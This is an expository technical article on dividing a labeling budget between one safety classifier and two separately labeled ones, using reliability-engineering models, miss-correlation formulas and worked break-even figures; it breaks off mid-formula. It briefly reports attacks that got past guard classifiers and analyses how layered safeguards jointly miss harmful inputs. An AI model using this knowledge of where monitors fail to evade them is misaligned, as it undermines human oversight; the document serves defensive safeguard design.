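# Splitting a labeling budget: one stronger safety classifier or two separately labeled ones

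## The choice between one safeguard and two

A safety classifier is a trained model that checks what a user sends to an AI system, or what the system writes back, and either flags it as harmful or lets it pass. It is one kind of safeguard, a component meant to stop harmful inputs or outputs. Many systems refuse to answer after a flag, while Anthropic's model Fable 5 passes a flagged biology request to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

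Developers train these classifiers on examples that annotators have labeled as harmful or not. Labels cost money, so suppose a developer can afford only a fixed number. It can use them all to train one classifier, or it can have a second team label some of the examples and use those labels to train a second classifier that checks the same inputs. A classifier trained on fewer labels generally misses more harmful cases, so splitting the budget is worthwhile only if the two classifiers miss different cases.

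### Where the labels come from

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method of training a safety classifier, in which people curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a written harm policy. The policy is not part of the training data, so the classifier learns it indirectly, from what the examples labeled unsafe have in common. Gathering enough examples is slow and expensive, and changing the policy means training again. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard to avoid these problems. It is a language model that takes the policy as an input at the time of use, so developers need no labels of their own. However, OpenAI also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better, which is one reason developers still buy labels.

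A labeling budget can pay for annotators' hours, for model time, or for people who check what models have labeled. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, partly human-annotated and partly synthetic. For the unlabeled samples, the team took a vote among several Qwen models, using a small hand-labeled set as the reference. The votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 on human-labeled validation data (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful cases found, and 1 is perfect). Anthropic develops its training data from a list of rules that separates allowed from blocked content.

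### Misses, false positives and the threshold

A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which an input is flagged. The threshold determines both the miss rate, which is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier lets pass, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives.

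*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets the threshold in two reasonable but very different ways. One maximizes the sum of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. The other uses the lowest score that any known harmful example received, which guarantees no misses on the observed data, however many false positives result. False positives are often mundane. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports flags on harmless prompts that used words such as "charge" or "punish" figuratively, though it adds that a notable portion of its apparent false positives were prompts whose benchmark labels were debatable.

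Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. When researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often.

A miss rate alone is therefore not very informative, since a classifier that flags everything misses nothing. To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then counted the attacks that got through. A comparison between one classifier and two also needs matched refusal rates.

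The miss rate also depends on which harmful cases arrive. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a language model protected by a single guard classifier. One automated attack succeeded in 3% of attempts, and another succeeded in 19% with a thirtieth of the search budget.

### Two classifiers under the either-flags rule

The simplest way to combine two classifiers is the either-flags rule, which blocks a case if at least one classifier flags it. Reliability engineers call this arrangement 1-out-of-2 and have long used it where a missed alarm is dangerous. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that nuclear plants have parallel channels that read plant data separately, and any one of them can trigger a safe shutdown.

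Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Design Diversity* that a system using this rule cannot fail more often than either of its channels, so adding a second classifier cannot increase misses. If the first classifier misses 100 of 1,000 harmful inputs, the system already blocks the other 900, and the second classifier can help only by catching some of the remaining 100. A classifier that also misses all of those 100 adds nothing, even if its overall record is excellent.

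Adding a second classifier can increase false positives, because a harmless case is blocked if either classifier flags it, while a harmful case gets through only if both miss it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) accounts for this asymmetry by counting the two kinds of error on separate sets of cases. If each classifier flags 0.1% of harmless inputs, the pair flags between 0.1% (if they flag the same inputs) and 0.2% (if they never overlap). To keep the total at 0.1%, a developer must usually raise both thresholds, and each classifier then misses somewhat more harmful cases than it would alone. A comparison that holds each classifier's own false-positive rate fixed leaves out this drawback.

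Some systems with two classifiers block a case only if both flag it, instead of following the either-flags rule. In one of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a more accurate one, which makes the decision. This arrangement saves compute and removes false positives, but the second classifier cannot catch harmful cases that the first one let through.

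### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that both classifiers let pass, and under the either-flags rule it is the miss rate of the whole system. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two separate miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here ρ, the miss correlation, is the correlation over harmful cases between one classifier missing and the other missing. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each classifier scores 1 on a case it misses and 0 on a case it catches, the average scores are p₁ and p₂, and the standard deviations are √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). The joint miss rate is the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations.

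For two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful cases, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Miss correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Share of the first classifier's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The top row shows the familiar argument for redundancy, in which two 10% miss rates multiply to 1%. This holds only when the misses are uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.5, the second classifier still catches nearly half of the harmful cases that the first one misses, but the system lets through more than five times as many as it would if the misses were uncorrelated. Misses can be substantially correlated in practice. In Yang's study, two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions, and 5.2% got past both. Negative correlation is also possible, but with two 10% miss rates it can only lower the joint miss rate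 from 1% to zero, which it reaches at ρ of about −0.11.

The identity assumes that both classifiers receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it fails for safeguards that run in sequence and alter the prompt, because the later one then receives a different text. Two classifiers that only flag prompts, without changing them, do not have this problem.

### Dividing a budget of N labels

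Let p(n) be the miss rate of a classifier trained on n labels, at a false-positive rate that keeps the whole system within its limit. If every label costs the same whichever team produces it, the developer has these options:

| Allocation | Miss rate of the system |
|---|---|
| All N labels to one classifier | p(N) |
| N/2 labels to each of two classifiers | p(N/2)² + ρ·p(N/2)·(1−p(N/2)) |
| An uneven split, n labels to one and N−n to the other | the joint-miss formula with p₁ = p(n) and p₂ = p(N−n) |

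The comparison depends on how quickly p(n) falls as labels accumulate and on the correlation ρ. For any given learning curve, there is a break-even value of ρ at which splitting the labels evenly between two classifiers gives the same miss rate as using them all to train one.

An uneven split leaves the main classifier most of its labels, and even a mediocre second classifier can be worth having. If the larger classifier misses 5% of harmful cases and the smaller one 20%, the pair would miss only 1% if their misses were uncorrelated. Two classifiers with different miss rates cannot reach ρ = 1, because the weaker one must miss some cases that the stronger one catches. Yang's formula puts the maximum for this pair at about 0.46. At that value the smaller classifier misses everything the larger one misses, and the pair still misses 5%, so a correlation that would be middling for two equal classifiers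 makes the second one useless here.

### What "separately labeled" requires

Two classifiers count as separately labeled when they learn from different examples, a different team labels each set without seeing the other team's work, and the teams don't share an adjudicator for disputed cases. Labeling projects often send disagreements to a senior reviewer. If the same reviewer decides for both teams, that person's interpretation of the policy enters both training sets in the cases where the policy is least clear.

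Common practices in building datasets unintentionally break these conditions. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) draws its dataset from existing safety datasets, relabeled with human adjudication. A classifier trained on it could share training examples with a classifier trained on one of the originals, even if no annotator worked on both. The Qwen team split its training data into two halves, trained models on each, and used each half's models to revise the other half's labels. This is a sensible way to find labeling errors, but two classifiers trained on the revised halves would fail the test because each half helped to label the other.

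Even when the labeling teams are strictly separated, the two classifiers still have a good deal in common. Both teams must work from the same harm policy because both classifiers are supposed to enforce it. If the policy omits a type of harm, two careful teams will both label it harmless, and both classifiers will learn to pass it. The classifiers also often start from the same base model, the general-purpose language model that a developer then trains on the labels. Among the guard models that *TRACE* (2026) lists, for instance, YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard both descend from Qwen3.

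*SAGE* (2026) states that layers sharing training data, base models or policy taxonomies fail together. Such a shared source of error is called a common cause, and it sets a minimum for the joint miss rate. If a gap in the policy makes both classifiers pass the same 2% of harmful cases, the pair misses at least 2% however many labels the developer buys under that policy.

Separate labels are also only one way to get safeguards that make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues combined an ordinary classifier with a linear probe, a very small model that reads the internal activations of the protected AI system. Both learned from the same distribution of data, yet their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and a weighted average of the two stopped more attacks than either did alone. A second set of labels may therefore not be the cheapest way for a developer to get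 different errors.

### Three views on the choice

Before anyone debated this choice for classifiers, software engineers debated whether to spend a fixed budget on one carefully built version of a program or on several versions written by separate teams, and their positions apply to classifiers too.

- **Concentrate.** Budgets are finite and diversity means dividing them, so the whole effort should go into one version done properly, a position set out in course slides, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, that draw on the computer scientist Lui Sha.
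- **Split.** Diverse channels running in parallel are significantly better than even the best single version, above all where failure is costly, as Hatton (1997) concluded in *N-version design versus one good version*.
- **Measure first.** Neither choice wins in general, because the answer depends on how strongly the failures are correlated, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, argue that nobody can be sure diversity pays without measuring that dependence.

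## When two half-budget classifiers beat one

A developer can use a learning curve and a limit on false positives to calculate how correlated two classifiers' misses can be before splitting the labels between them no longer helps. Choosing between one classifier and two is a small instance of a problem that reliability engineers have studied since the 1950s, and their work also provides a simple model of shared failures.

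### The redundancy-allocation problem

In the redundancy-allocation problem, a designer chooses which components to buy from a catalog and how many to install side by side, given each component's fixed price and reliability. The aim is either the most reliable system within a budget or the cheapest system that reaches a required reliability. Coit and Zio, in *The Evolution of System Reliability Optimization*, describe this as the most widely studied problem in their field. *On Optimal Redundancy* addresses an early version, in which a system must run for a fixed period with only the spare parts packed at the start. It shows which spares to pack, within a fixed spending limit, to make continued operation most likely.

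A safety classifier's reliability depends on how many labels the developer buys for it, whereas a component chosen from a catalog has a fixed reliability. Coit and Zio describe a different problem, reliability allocation, in which the system's layout is fixed and the designer pays more for more reliable components. In the combined version, the reliability-redundancy allocation problem, the designer chooses both how many components to install and how reliable to make each one.

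A developer dividing a labeling budget chooses both the number of classifiers and the reliability of each. Each classifier is a component, and its reliability is the share of harmful cases it catches. The learning curve p(n) gives that share for a classifier trained on n labels. With N labels, the developer can train one classifier on all of them or two less reliable ones on N/2 each. Much of the literature leaves this option out. Hsieh (2025) observes that most studies of systems with several levels treat component reliability as fixed, which makes costs easy to calculate but limits practical use.

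The closest precedent comes from software. In *Trade-offs in developing fault tolerant software* (1993), Vaidya, Singh and Krishna worked out how to divide limited testing time among a program's redundant modules to make the whole program as reliable as possible. Testing improves a module much as labels improve a classifier, and time spent on one module is not available for the others.

Their programs use recovery blocks, in which a module produces a result, an acceptance test checks it, and a backup module takes over if the test rejects it. Vaidya and colleagues note that the test's coverage (the share of errors it catches) and its false-alarm probability may be linked, so a developer cannot always improve both. A classifier's threshold poses the same difficulty, and the threshold matters more in the labeling problem than the labels do.

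### How common causes change the best design

Much of the work on redundancy allocation assumes that components fail independently. *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) explicitly assumes this, and also that components are identical and either work or fail. Kotz, Lai and Xie (2003), in *On the Effect of Redundancy for Systems with Dependent Components*, object that components are seldom independent in practice, and that the benefit of adding one may be quite different when they are dependent.

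*Optimization of system reliability in the presence of common cause failures* (2007) solves the allocation problem under three interpretations of common cause failures, and its solutions support the view that modeling these failures leads to different and better designs. In *Heterogeneous redundancy optimization for multi-state series–parallel systems subject to common cause failures*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2010) found that mixing components of different types was a very effective way to reach a required reliability at the lowest cost. Cunningham and colleagues mixed types in this way when they paired a linear probe with a classifier.

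The size of the change depends on how close the original decision was. Siopa, Garção and Silva (2013), in *Component redundancy allocation in optimal cost preventive maintenance scheduling*, calculated the cheapest number of units for a system that keeps running while at least one unit works. They tried nine combinations of wear pattern and failure cost, first with independent failures and then with a tenth of failures due to common causes. The best number of units changed in only one combination, where it fell from two to one. With independent failures, the second unit in that combination had reduced the long-run cost per unit of time only from 27.6 to 27.3. In a system that needed two working units, the best number fell from five to four in some cases.

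So a modest amount of shared failure does not rule out redundancy. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* concludes that the value of redundancy depends on how prevalent common causes are, how many redundant units there are, and the ratio of cost to benefit. It calls general criticism of redundancy misguided.

### The beta factor

The usual measure of common-cause failure is the beta factor, which dates from the nuclear industry of the mid-1970s. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, defines β as the fraction of one channel's failures that come from a common cause. The model assumes that such a cause makes every channel fail at once. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, found 20 versions of the model in use. The original predicts suitably for systems with little redundancy, such as 1-out-of-2,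 but is too pessimistic for larger ones.

Suppose each of two classifiers misses a share p of harmful cases. Common causes account for βp, and those cases get past both. The remaining misses, (1−β)p for each classifier, coincide only by chance. Adding the parts gives

joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

The approximation is good when p is small, but Siopa and colleagues noticed that it breaks down when p is large. If each unit is certain to fail, the system must fail too, yet the formula gives a probability below 1 (0.75 when β = 0.5). They therefore apply β to the system as a whole, which for two units gives βp + (1−β)p². This equals p² + βp(1−p), the exact joint-miss formula for two equally good classifiers with β in place of ρ, so the beta factor in the corrected form equals the miss correlation.

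Common causes keep the joint miss rate from falling below βp, and Jones (2025) stresses in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that no amount of redundancy can get below this floor. Splitting a fixed labeling budget can even raise the floor. Each classifier gets fewer labels, so p rises, and if β stays the same, βp rises too.

Engineers usually assign β small values. Jones writes that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of a safety system and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and valves. An older checklist by Humphreys gives at most 30%, for a system that gets the worst mark on every question.

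These values describe hardware, where two identical sensors may wear out at different times. Two copies of the same classifier miss exactly the same inputs, so β need not be small for classifiers. In Yang's study of language-model judges, about half of the dangerous actions that one judge missed were also missed by the other, a fraction well above the highest value on Humphreys's scale.

Rausand and Lundteigen also distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several components to that cause. Removing a root cause reduces independent failures as well as shared ones. So correcting a gap in the harm policy would help a developer with one classifier as much as a developer with two, whereas hiring a separate labeling team reduces only the coupling between two classifiers.

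### The break-even on misses alone

Suppose the miss rate p(n) is proportional to n^−α, where n is the number of labels. Doubling the labels then cuts misses by about 19% if α = 0.3 and by half if α = 1. Halving the labels multiplies the miss rate by 2^α. Much of the case for concentrating the labels on one classifier depends on how large α is for real classifiers, which has to be measured.

Let p now stand for the miss rate of a half-budget classifier. One classifier trained on all the labels misses 2^−α · p, so two half-budget classifiers miss less when

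p² + ρp(1−p) < 2^−α · p

Dividing both sides by p gives

p + ρ(1−p) < 2^−α

The left side is the probability that one classifier misses a harmful case that the other has already missed. With α = 0.3 the right side is 0.81, so splitting wins if the second classifier catches more than 19% of what gets past the first. Solving for the correlation gives the break-even value:

ρ* = (2^−α − p) / (1−p)

Assume, for example, that one classifier trained on the whole budget misses 10% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate, and that α = 0.3. These inputs are assumptions, so any figures derived from them are calculations, not measurements of a real classifier.

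Halving the labels raises the miss rate from 10% to 12.3%. The break-even correlation is then (0.812 − 0.123) / (1 − 0.123), or 0.79. Judged on misses alone, two classifiers would be better unless they missed nearly the same cases.

The same arithmetic extends to k classifiers. If each is trained on N/k labels and misses a share p, the corrected beta-factor form becomes βp + (1−β)p^k. When β is 0.1, the system misses 2.6% with two classifiers, 1.63% with three, 1.56% with four and 1.63% with five. When β is 0.5, the miss rate is lowest with two classifiers, at 6.9%. Bai, Yun and Chung (1991) proved a related result for hardware in *Redundancy optimization of k-out-of-n systems with common-cause failures*: when the model includes common causes, a single finite number of redundant units minimizes the average cost.

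### Holding total false positives at 1%

The figure of 0.79 makes the pair look better than it is, because each half-budget classifier is allowed as many false positives as the single classifier. If the two never flag the same harmless input, each must have a false positive rate of 0.5% to keep the combined rate at 1%.

Calculating this loss requires a model of the scores. A common model assumes that the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the scores of harmful inputs follow another with the same width but a higher center. The separation d is the distance between the two centers, measured in standard deviations, and a larger d means a better classifier.

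The calculation goes as follows:

1. The single classifier flags 1% of harmless inputs, so its threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless center. It misses 10% of harmful inputs, so the threshold lies 1.28 below the harmful center. Its separation is 2.33 + 1.28, or 3.61.
2. A half-budget classifier misses 12.3% at the same 1% false-positive rate. Its threshold lies 1.16 below the harmful center, which gives a separation of 3.49.
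3. To flag only 0.5% of harmless inputs, the half-budget classifier needs a threshold 2.58 above the harmless center. That is only 0.91 below the harmful center, and 18.1% of harmful inputs now score too low.

With p at 18.1%, the pair's joint miss rate is 0.033 + 0.148ρ, which equals the single classifier's 10% at ρ* = 0.45. The pair misses 3.3% if the two classifiers' misses are uncorrelated, 7.7% at ρ = 0.3, 12.2% at ρ = 0.6, and the full 18.1% if both miss the same items. To break even, the second classifier must now catch 45% of the first one's misses, up from 19%.

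Halving the labels raises each classifier's miss rate by 2.3 percentage points, and halving the false-positive allowance raises it by another 5.8 points. In this example, the shared limit on false positives is therefore the larger obstacle to splitting. Even if the number of labels made no difference (α = 0), each classifier would still miss 15.1% at the tighter threshold, and the pair would do worse than the single classifier at correlations above 0.60.

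The table repeats the calculation for other values of α, always starting from a single classifier that misses 10% at a 1% false-positive rate.

| α | Miss rate of each half-budget classifier at 0.5% false positives | ρ* on misses alone | ρ* with total false positives held at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.1% | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 18.1% | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 20.5% | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 27.7% | 0.38 | 0.12 |

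When more labels help a great deal, as in the bottom row, the two classifiers must be almost uncorrelated for the split to be better. The other assumptions matter less. If the single classifier missed only 1% instead of 10%, ρ* at α = 0.3 would be 0.42. If the limit on false positives were 0.1%, the refusal rate at which Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers, ρ* would be 0.51. All these figures are for two teams whose labels are equally accurate and cost the same, and they would be lower if the second team's labels were less accurate or cost more.

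Overlapping false positives would raise the break-even values, because each classifier could then use a looser threshold. If each classifier shared half of its false positives with the other, each could flag 0.67% of harmless inputs, and ρ* would rise from 0.45 to 0.57. Complete overlap would bring it back to 0.79. Chance overlap has almost no effect, because two independent classifiers at 0.5% would both flag only about one in 40,000 harmless inputs. A developer would need to measure the overlap on harmless traffic before using a higher break-even value.

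Real systems can also exceed a false-positive limit they were predicted to meet. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards on harmless prompts. Based on the safeguards' separate rates, the stack should have wrongly refused 60% of the prompts, but it refused 83%. Some of the safeguards altered the prompt or the model's output, which plain classifiers don't do. But Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that thresholds that blocked 1% of one collection of harmless instructions did not keep that rate on other harmless text, and this problem can affect any classifier with a threshold.

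### Averaging the two scores

The either-flags rule uses only the two verdicts and discards each classifier's confidence. If both classifiers output a score, a developer can average the scores and apply one threshold to the average. The two classifiers then no longer have to split the false-positive allowance between them.

Averaging helps because part of each classifier's error cancels out. Suppose both classifiers have separation d, and let r be the correlation between their scores among harmful inputs, and likewise among harmless ones. Averaging leaves the distance between the two centers unchanged. It shrinks the variance of the scores to (1+r)/2 of what it was, so the separation grows:

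separation of the average = d · √(2/(1+r))

In the running example, the average of two half-budget classifiers must raise the separation from 3.49 to at least 3.61, a gain of 3.5%, to match the single classifier. It exceeds that whenever r is below 0.87. With r = 0.5, the average misses 4.5% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate, less than half as many as the single classifier misses. The break-even value of r is 0.96 if α is 0.1, and 0.54 if α is 1.

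This 0.87 is not comparable to the 0.45 for the either-flags rule, because r and ρ measure different things. The score correlation r reflects whether the two scores rise and fall together over all harmful inputs, including those that both classifiers catch easily. The miss correlation ρ reflects only whether the two scores fall below their thresholds on the same inputs. Two scores can move together closely and still land on opposite sides of a threshold. Under the normal model, ρ is smaller than r whenever r is between 0 and 1, and ρ changes when the developer moves the threshold, while r does not.

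When two classifiers each miss 18.1%, a score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a miss correlation of 0.36, which is below the break-even of 0.45. A developer who compared the score correlation with the break-even would wrongly reject the pair, which misses 8.7% while the single classifier misses 10%.

Expressing both combination rules in terms of r allows a fair comparison. If harmless scores are as correlated as harmful ones, some false positives overlap, and the either-flags rule breaks even at r of about 0.78, where ρ is about 0.52. Under these assumptions, averaging breaks even at a somewhat higher r, and it gains more when the correlation is low. At r = 0, averaging would miss 0.5%, while the either-flags rule would miss 3.3%.

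Averaging can lose this advantage if an attacker finds an input that one classifier rates as extremely safe, because that score can pull the average below the threshold even when the other classifier would have flagged the input. The either-flags rule would still block it. Averaging also requires both scores to be on a comparable scale, and scores from two separately built classifiers may not be.

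### Uneven splits

The developer can divide the labels unequally. In *RRAP-CM*, Dobani, Ardakan and colleagues (2019) dropped the usual assumption that all redundant components in a subsystem are equally reliable, and found more reliable designs for every problem they tested. The best division of labels depends on the correlation between the two classifiers.

When misses are uncorrelated, an equal split is best, because the joint miss rate p(n) · p(N−n) is proportional to (n(N−n))^−α, which is smallest at n = N/2. At the opposite extreme, the smaller classifier catches nothing that the larger one misses. The system's miss rate is then the larger classifier's, p(n), so it is best to give that classifier the whole budget.

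The table compares some splits in the running example. It divides the 1% false-positive allowance in the same proportion as the labels and assumes that false positives do not overlap.

| Division of labels | Joint miss rate if misses are uncorrelated | Joint miss rate if the smaller classifier catches nothing new |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 90/10 | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| 80/20 | 4.1% | 12.3% |
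| 50/50 | 3.3% | 18.1% |

An 80/20 split achieves most of the possible gain and risks far less than an equal split. Its miss rate is 0.8 percentage points higher than the equal split's if the two classifiers' misses are uncorrelated, but 5.8 points lower if the second classifier turns out to be useless. A developer who has no idea how correlated the misses will be could reasonably prefer the 80/20 split.

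An uneven split is a hedge, though, and it does not make a pair better than a single classifier when the pair's misses are too closely correlated. On misses alone, the equal split and the single classifier tie at 10% when ρ is 0.79. At the same ρ, a 70/30 split misses 10.3%.

The break-even correlation also depends on the split. In the 80/20 case, with false positives counted, the larger classifier misses 12.3% and the smaller 33.2%. The pair ties with the single classifier at ρ = 0.38, compared with 0.45 for an equal split. Because the two miss rates differ, ρ cannot exceed 0.53. At a measured correlation of 0.42, the pair would beat the single classifier with an equal split but lose to it with an 80/20 split.

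## The case for putting all labels into one safeguard

Splitting a budget weakens each part, so the gain from having two parts must make up for that loss. Sha (2001) made this argument most clearly in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, an article about software. Sha asked whether diverse versions of a program still make a system more robust, as many engineers believed, when one budget has to pay for all of them.

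### Sha's model of effort and reliability

The University of Illinois slides list the three postulates Sha starts from. More complex software is harder to make reliable. Programmers fix the obvious bugs quickly, but the last few are much harder to find and may never be found. Budgets are finite, so a team that wants n versions has to divide its effort among them.

A simple function satisfies the first two postulates:

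R(t) = e^(−kCt/E)

A program's failure rate is kC/E, where C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. Doubling the effort therefore halves the failure rate. Each further doubling takes twice as much additional effort as the one before and removes half as many failures.

The slides apply this to a component that runs for ten years on average before it fails, if it gets the whole budget. Its failure rate is 0.1 per year, so it survives the first year with probability e^(−0.1), or 0.905. If three teams each build a version with a third of the budget, each version's failure rate triples to 0.3 and its chance of surviving the year drops to 0.741. Under majority voting, the system works while at least two versions work. The probability of this is 3r² − 2r³, where r is the chance for one version, which gives 0.833. The trio therefore has a 16.7% chance of failing within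 the year, compared with 9.5% for the single version, even though assuming that the three versions fail independently favors the trio.

Three versions built with a full budget each would cost three times as much and survive the year with probability 0.975. So voting helps here, and the loss comes entirely from dividing the budget. Foo notes, in slides presenting the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, that the single version does better nearly all the time. In this example, the three versions that share one budget are ahead only for about the first five months, while failures are still rare.

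Correlated failures strengthen the case for one safeguard. Foo adds that no method can guarantee that different versions will have independent faults, and that no reliable method measures the harm done by correlated ones. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* accepts that extra versions improve reliability somewhat, but argues that even a small chance of shared faults makes the improvement too small to justify the cost. In *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini describe opponents of diversity as holding that better engineering of one version would bring similar benefits at less cost and with a less complex project. Hatton studied the same question and came to the opposite conclusion.

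### Voting rules and thresholds

Sha's trio needs a majority because three programs can produce three different outputs, and the system has to pick one. A safety classifier only flags or passes, so a developer with two classifiers can flag whatever either one flags. In Sha's model, a version built on half the budget fails within a year with probability 0.181. If one working version is enough and failures are independent, two such versions both fail with probability 0.033, compared with 0.095 for a single version built on the full budget. The pair is less likely to fail than the single version at any failure correlation below 0.42.

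Sha's analysis includes a case like this and also covers recovery blocks, the design with an acceptance test that Vaidya and colleagues studied. A recovery block needs only one of its three versions to succeed. Under that rule, the formula in Foo's slides gives the same three versions, each built with a third of the budget, a 0.983 probability of surviving the year. The single version's probability is 0.905, so it does worse than the three versions under this rule, though it does better under the other. Foo therefore reports Sha as finding that dividing resources can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture.

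However, the recovery-block figure assumes a perfect acceptance test, which Sha conceded is hard to build. Two classifiers have no such test, and the stricter thresholds they need lowered the break-even correlation at α = 1 from 0.38 to 0.12 in the earlier calculation. A developer has a good reason to train one classifier if its performance improves with more labels as steeply as Sha's function implies and the developer must limit false positives.

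Adjustable thresholds also change the results of majority voting. Suppose three classifiers are each trained on a third of the labels, and the system blocks a request when at least two flag it. Because one flag is not enough to block a request, each classifier can flag 5.9% of harmless inputs while the system stays at 1%. Assume that one classifier trained on all the labels misses 10%, that α = 1, that scores follow the bell curves used before, and that the three make independent errors. Each third-budget classifier then misses 9.9% at its looser threshold, and the majority misses 2.8%. Sha's programs have no threshold to loosen, so his trio cannot recover its losses this way. The 2.8% figure depends heavily on independence. If the three classifiers always agreed, the system would behave like one third-budget classifier and miss 30%.

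### A simple backup in place of a second full version

Sha recommended pairing the complex program with a much simpler one that meets only the critical requirements, rather than relying on a single component. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, a sophisticated controller normally runs the machine. Switching logic hands control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover it. Foo's example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

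In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation supervised by Sha, Crenshaw (2008) applied the design to a laboratory testbed where computer-controlled cars had been colliding. In trials of the new version, the vision system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time, and cars stopped when their location was uncertain.

In the University of Illinois slides, the backup has a tenth of the main program's complexity. If it also gets a tenth of the budget, its failure rate is 0.1 per year, the same as the original single version's, and the main program keeps 90% of the effort. If the two fail independently and the backup always takes over in time, the system fails in the first year with probability 0.010, compared with 0.033 for two full-complexity versions with half the budget each. The simple program by itself, with the whole budget, would also fail with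 probability 0.010, so nearly all of the gain comes from simplicity. Crenshaw describes the benefit as the safety of one algorithm combined with the features of the other.

The nearest equivalent for a labeling budget is an uneven split in which the second classifier has a narrower task, such as recognizing a single severe category of harm. This narrower task would require fewer labels, but the second classifier could catch only what the first one misses in that category.

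The comparison with Simplex is weaker on assurance. Engineers trust the simple controller because they can verify it with formal methods, but nobody has a formal specification of a harmful request. Sha's sorting example shows how much depends on the specification. A fast but complicated routine sorts a list, and a slow, simple routine then goes over the result, which takes little time if the list is already in order. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* points out that this check would not detect items lost by the fast routine. A narrow classifier has the same weakness wherever its harm policy has a gap. Simplex's switching logic also depends on measurements that show trouble coming, and a harmful request that gets past a classifier gives no such warning.

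### How steep measured learning curves are

In Sha's function, the failure rate is inversely proportional to effort. When failures are rare, this corresponds to a learning curve with α = 1. Most of the learning curves measured recently for text classifiers are flatter.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) trained classifiers on five public datasets, using anywhere from 100 labels to the full training set. The table covers two of their models: the text encoder DeBERTa and an adapter, which is a small trained addition to the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-4B. Error is 1 minus the F1 score averaged over categories, so it combines misses and false flags. Each exponent is calculated from the two errors in its row.

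| Task and model | Labels | Error | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DeBERTa | 100 to 15,330 | 46.3% to 29.7% | 0.09 |
| Hate speech, adapter | 100 to 2,500 | 41.6% to 33.3% | 0.07 |
| Financial sentiment, DeBERTa | 100 to 2,500 | 35.6% to 14.4% | 0.28 |
| 150 user intents, adapter | 100 to 2,500 | 4.8% to 1.8% | 0.30 |
| Question type, DeBERTa | 100 to 2,500 | 18.5% to 3.4% | 0.53 |
| 64 user intents, DeBERTa | 2,500 to 5,000 | 14.8% to 6.5% | 1.2 |

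Hate speech is the only one of these tasks that resembles content moderation, and it has the flattest curve. Cutting DeBERTa's labels from 5,000 to 2,500 on this task raises the error only from 30.9% to 32.2%. The one exponent above 1 is probably too high. Iqbal and colleagues suspect that their fixed training schedule stopped too early at intermediate budgets. When they reran the experiment with a different schedule, 1,000 labels gave a lower error (12.7%) than 2,500 had before.

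The most extensive measurements for safety come from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes on the activations of 20 language models, using from 32 to a million labels. Their error measure is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive and a random negative example in the wrong order, so 50% is guessing. To make the tasks hard, they wrote the examples in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. A curve with a floor fits the results:

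error = f + (0.5 − f) · D₀/(D + D₀)

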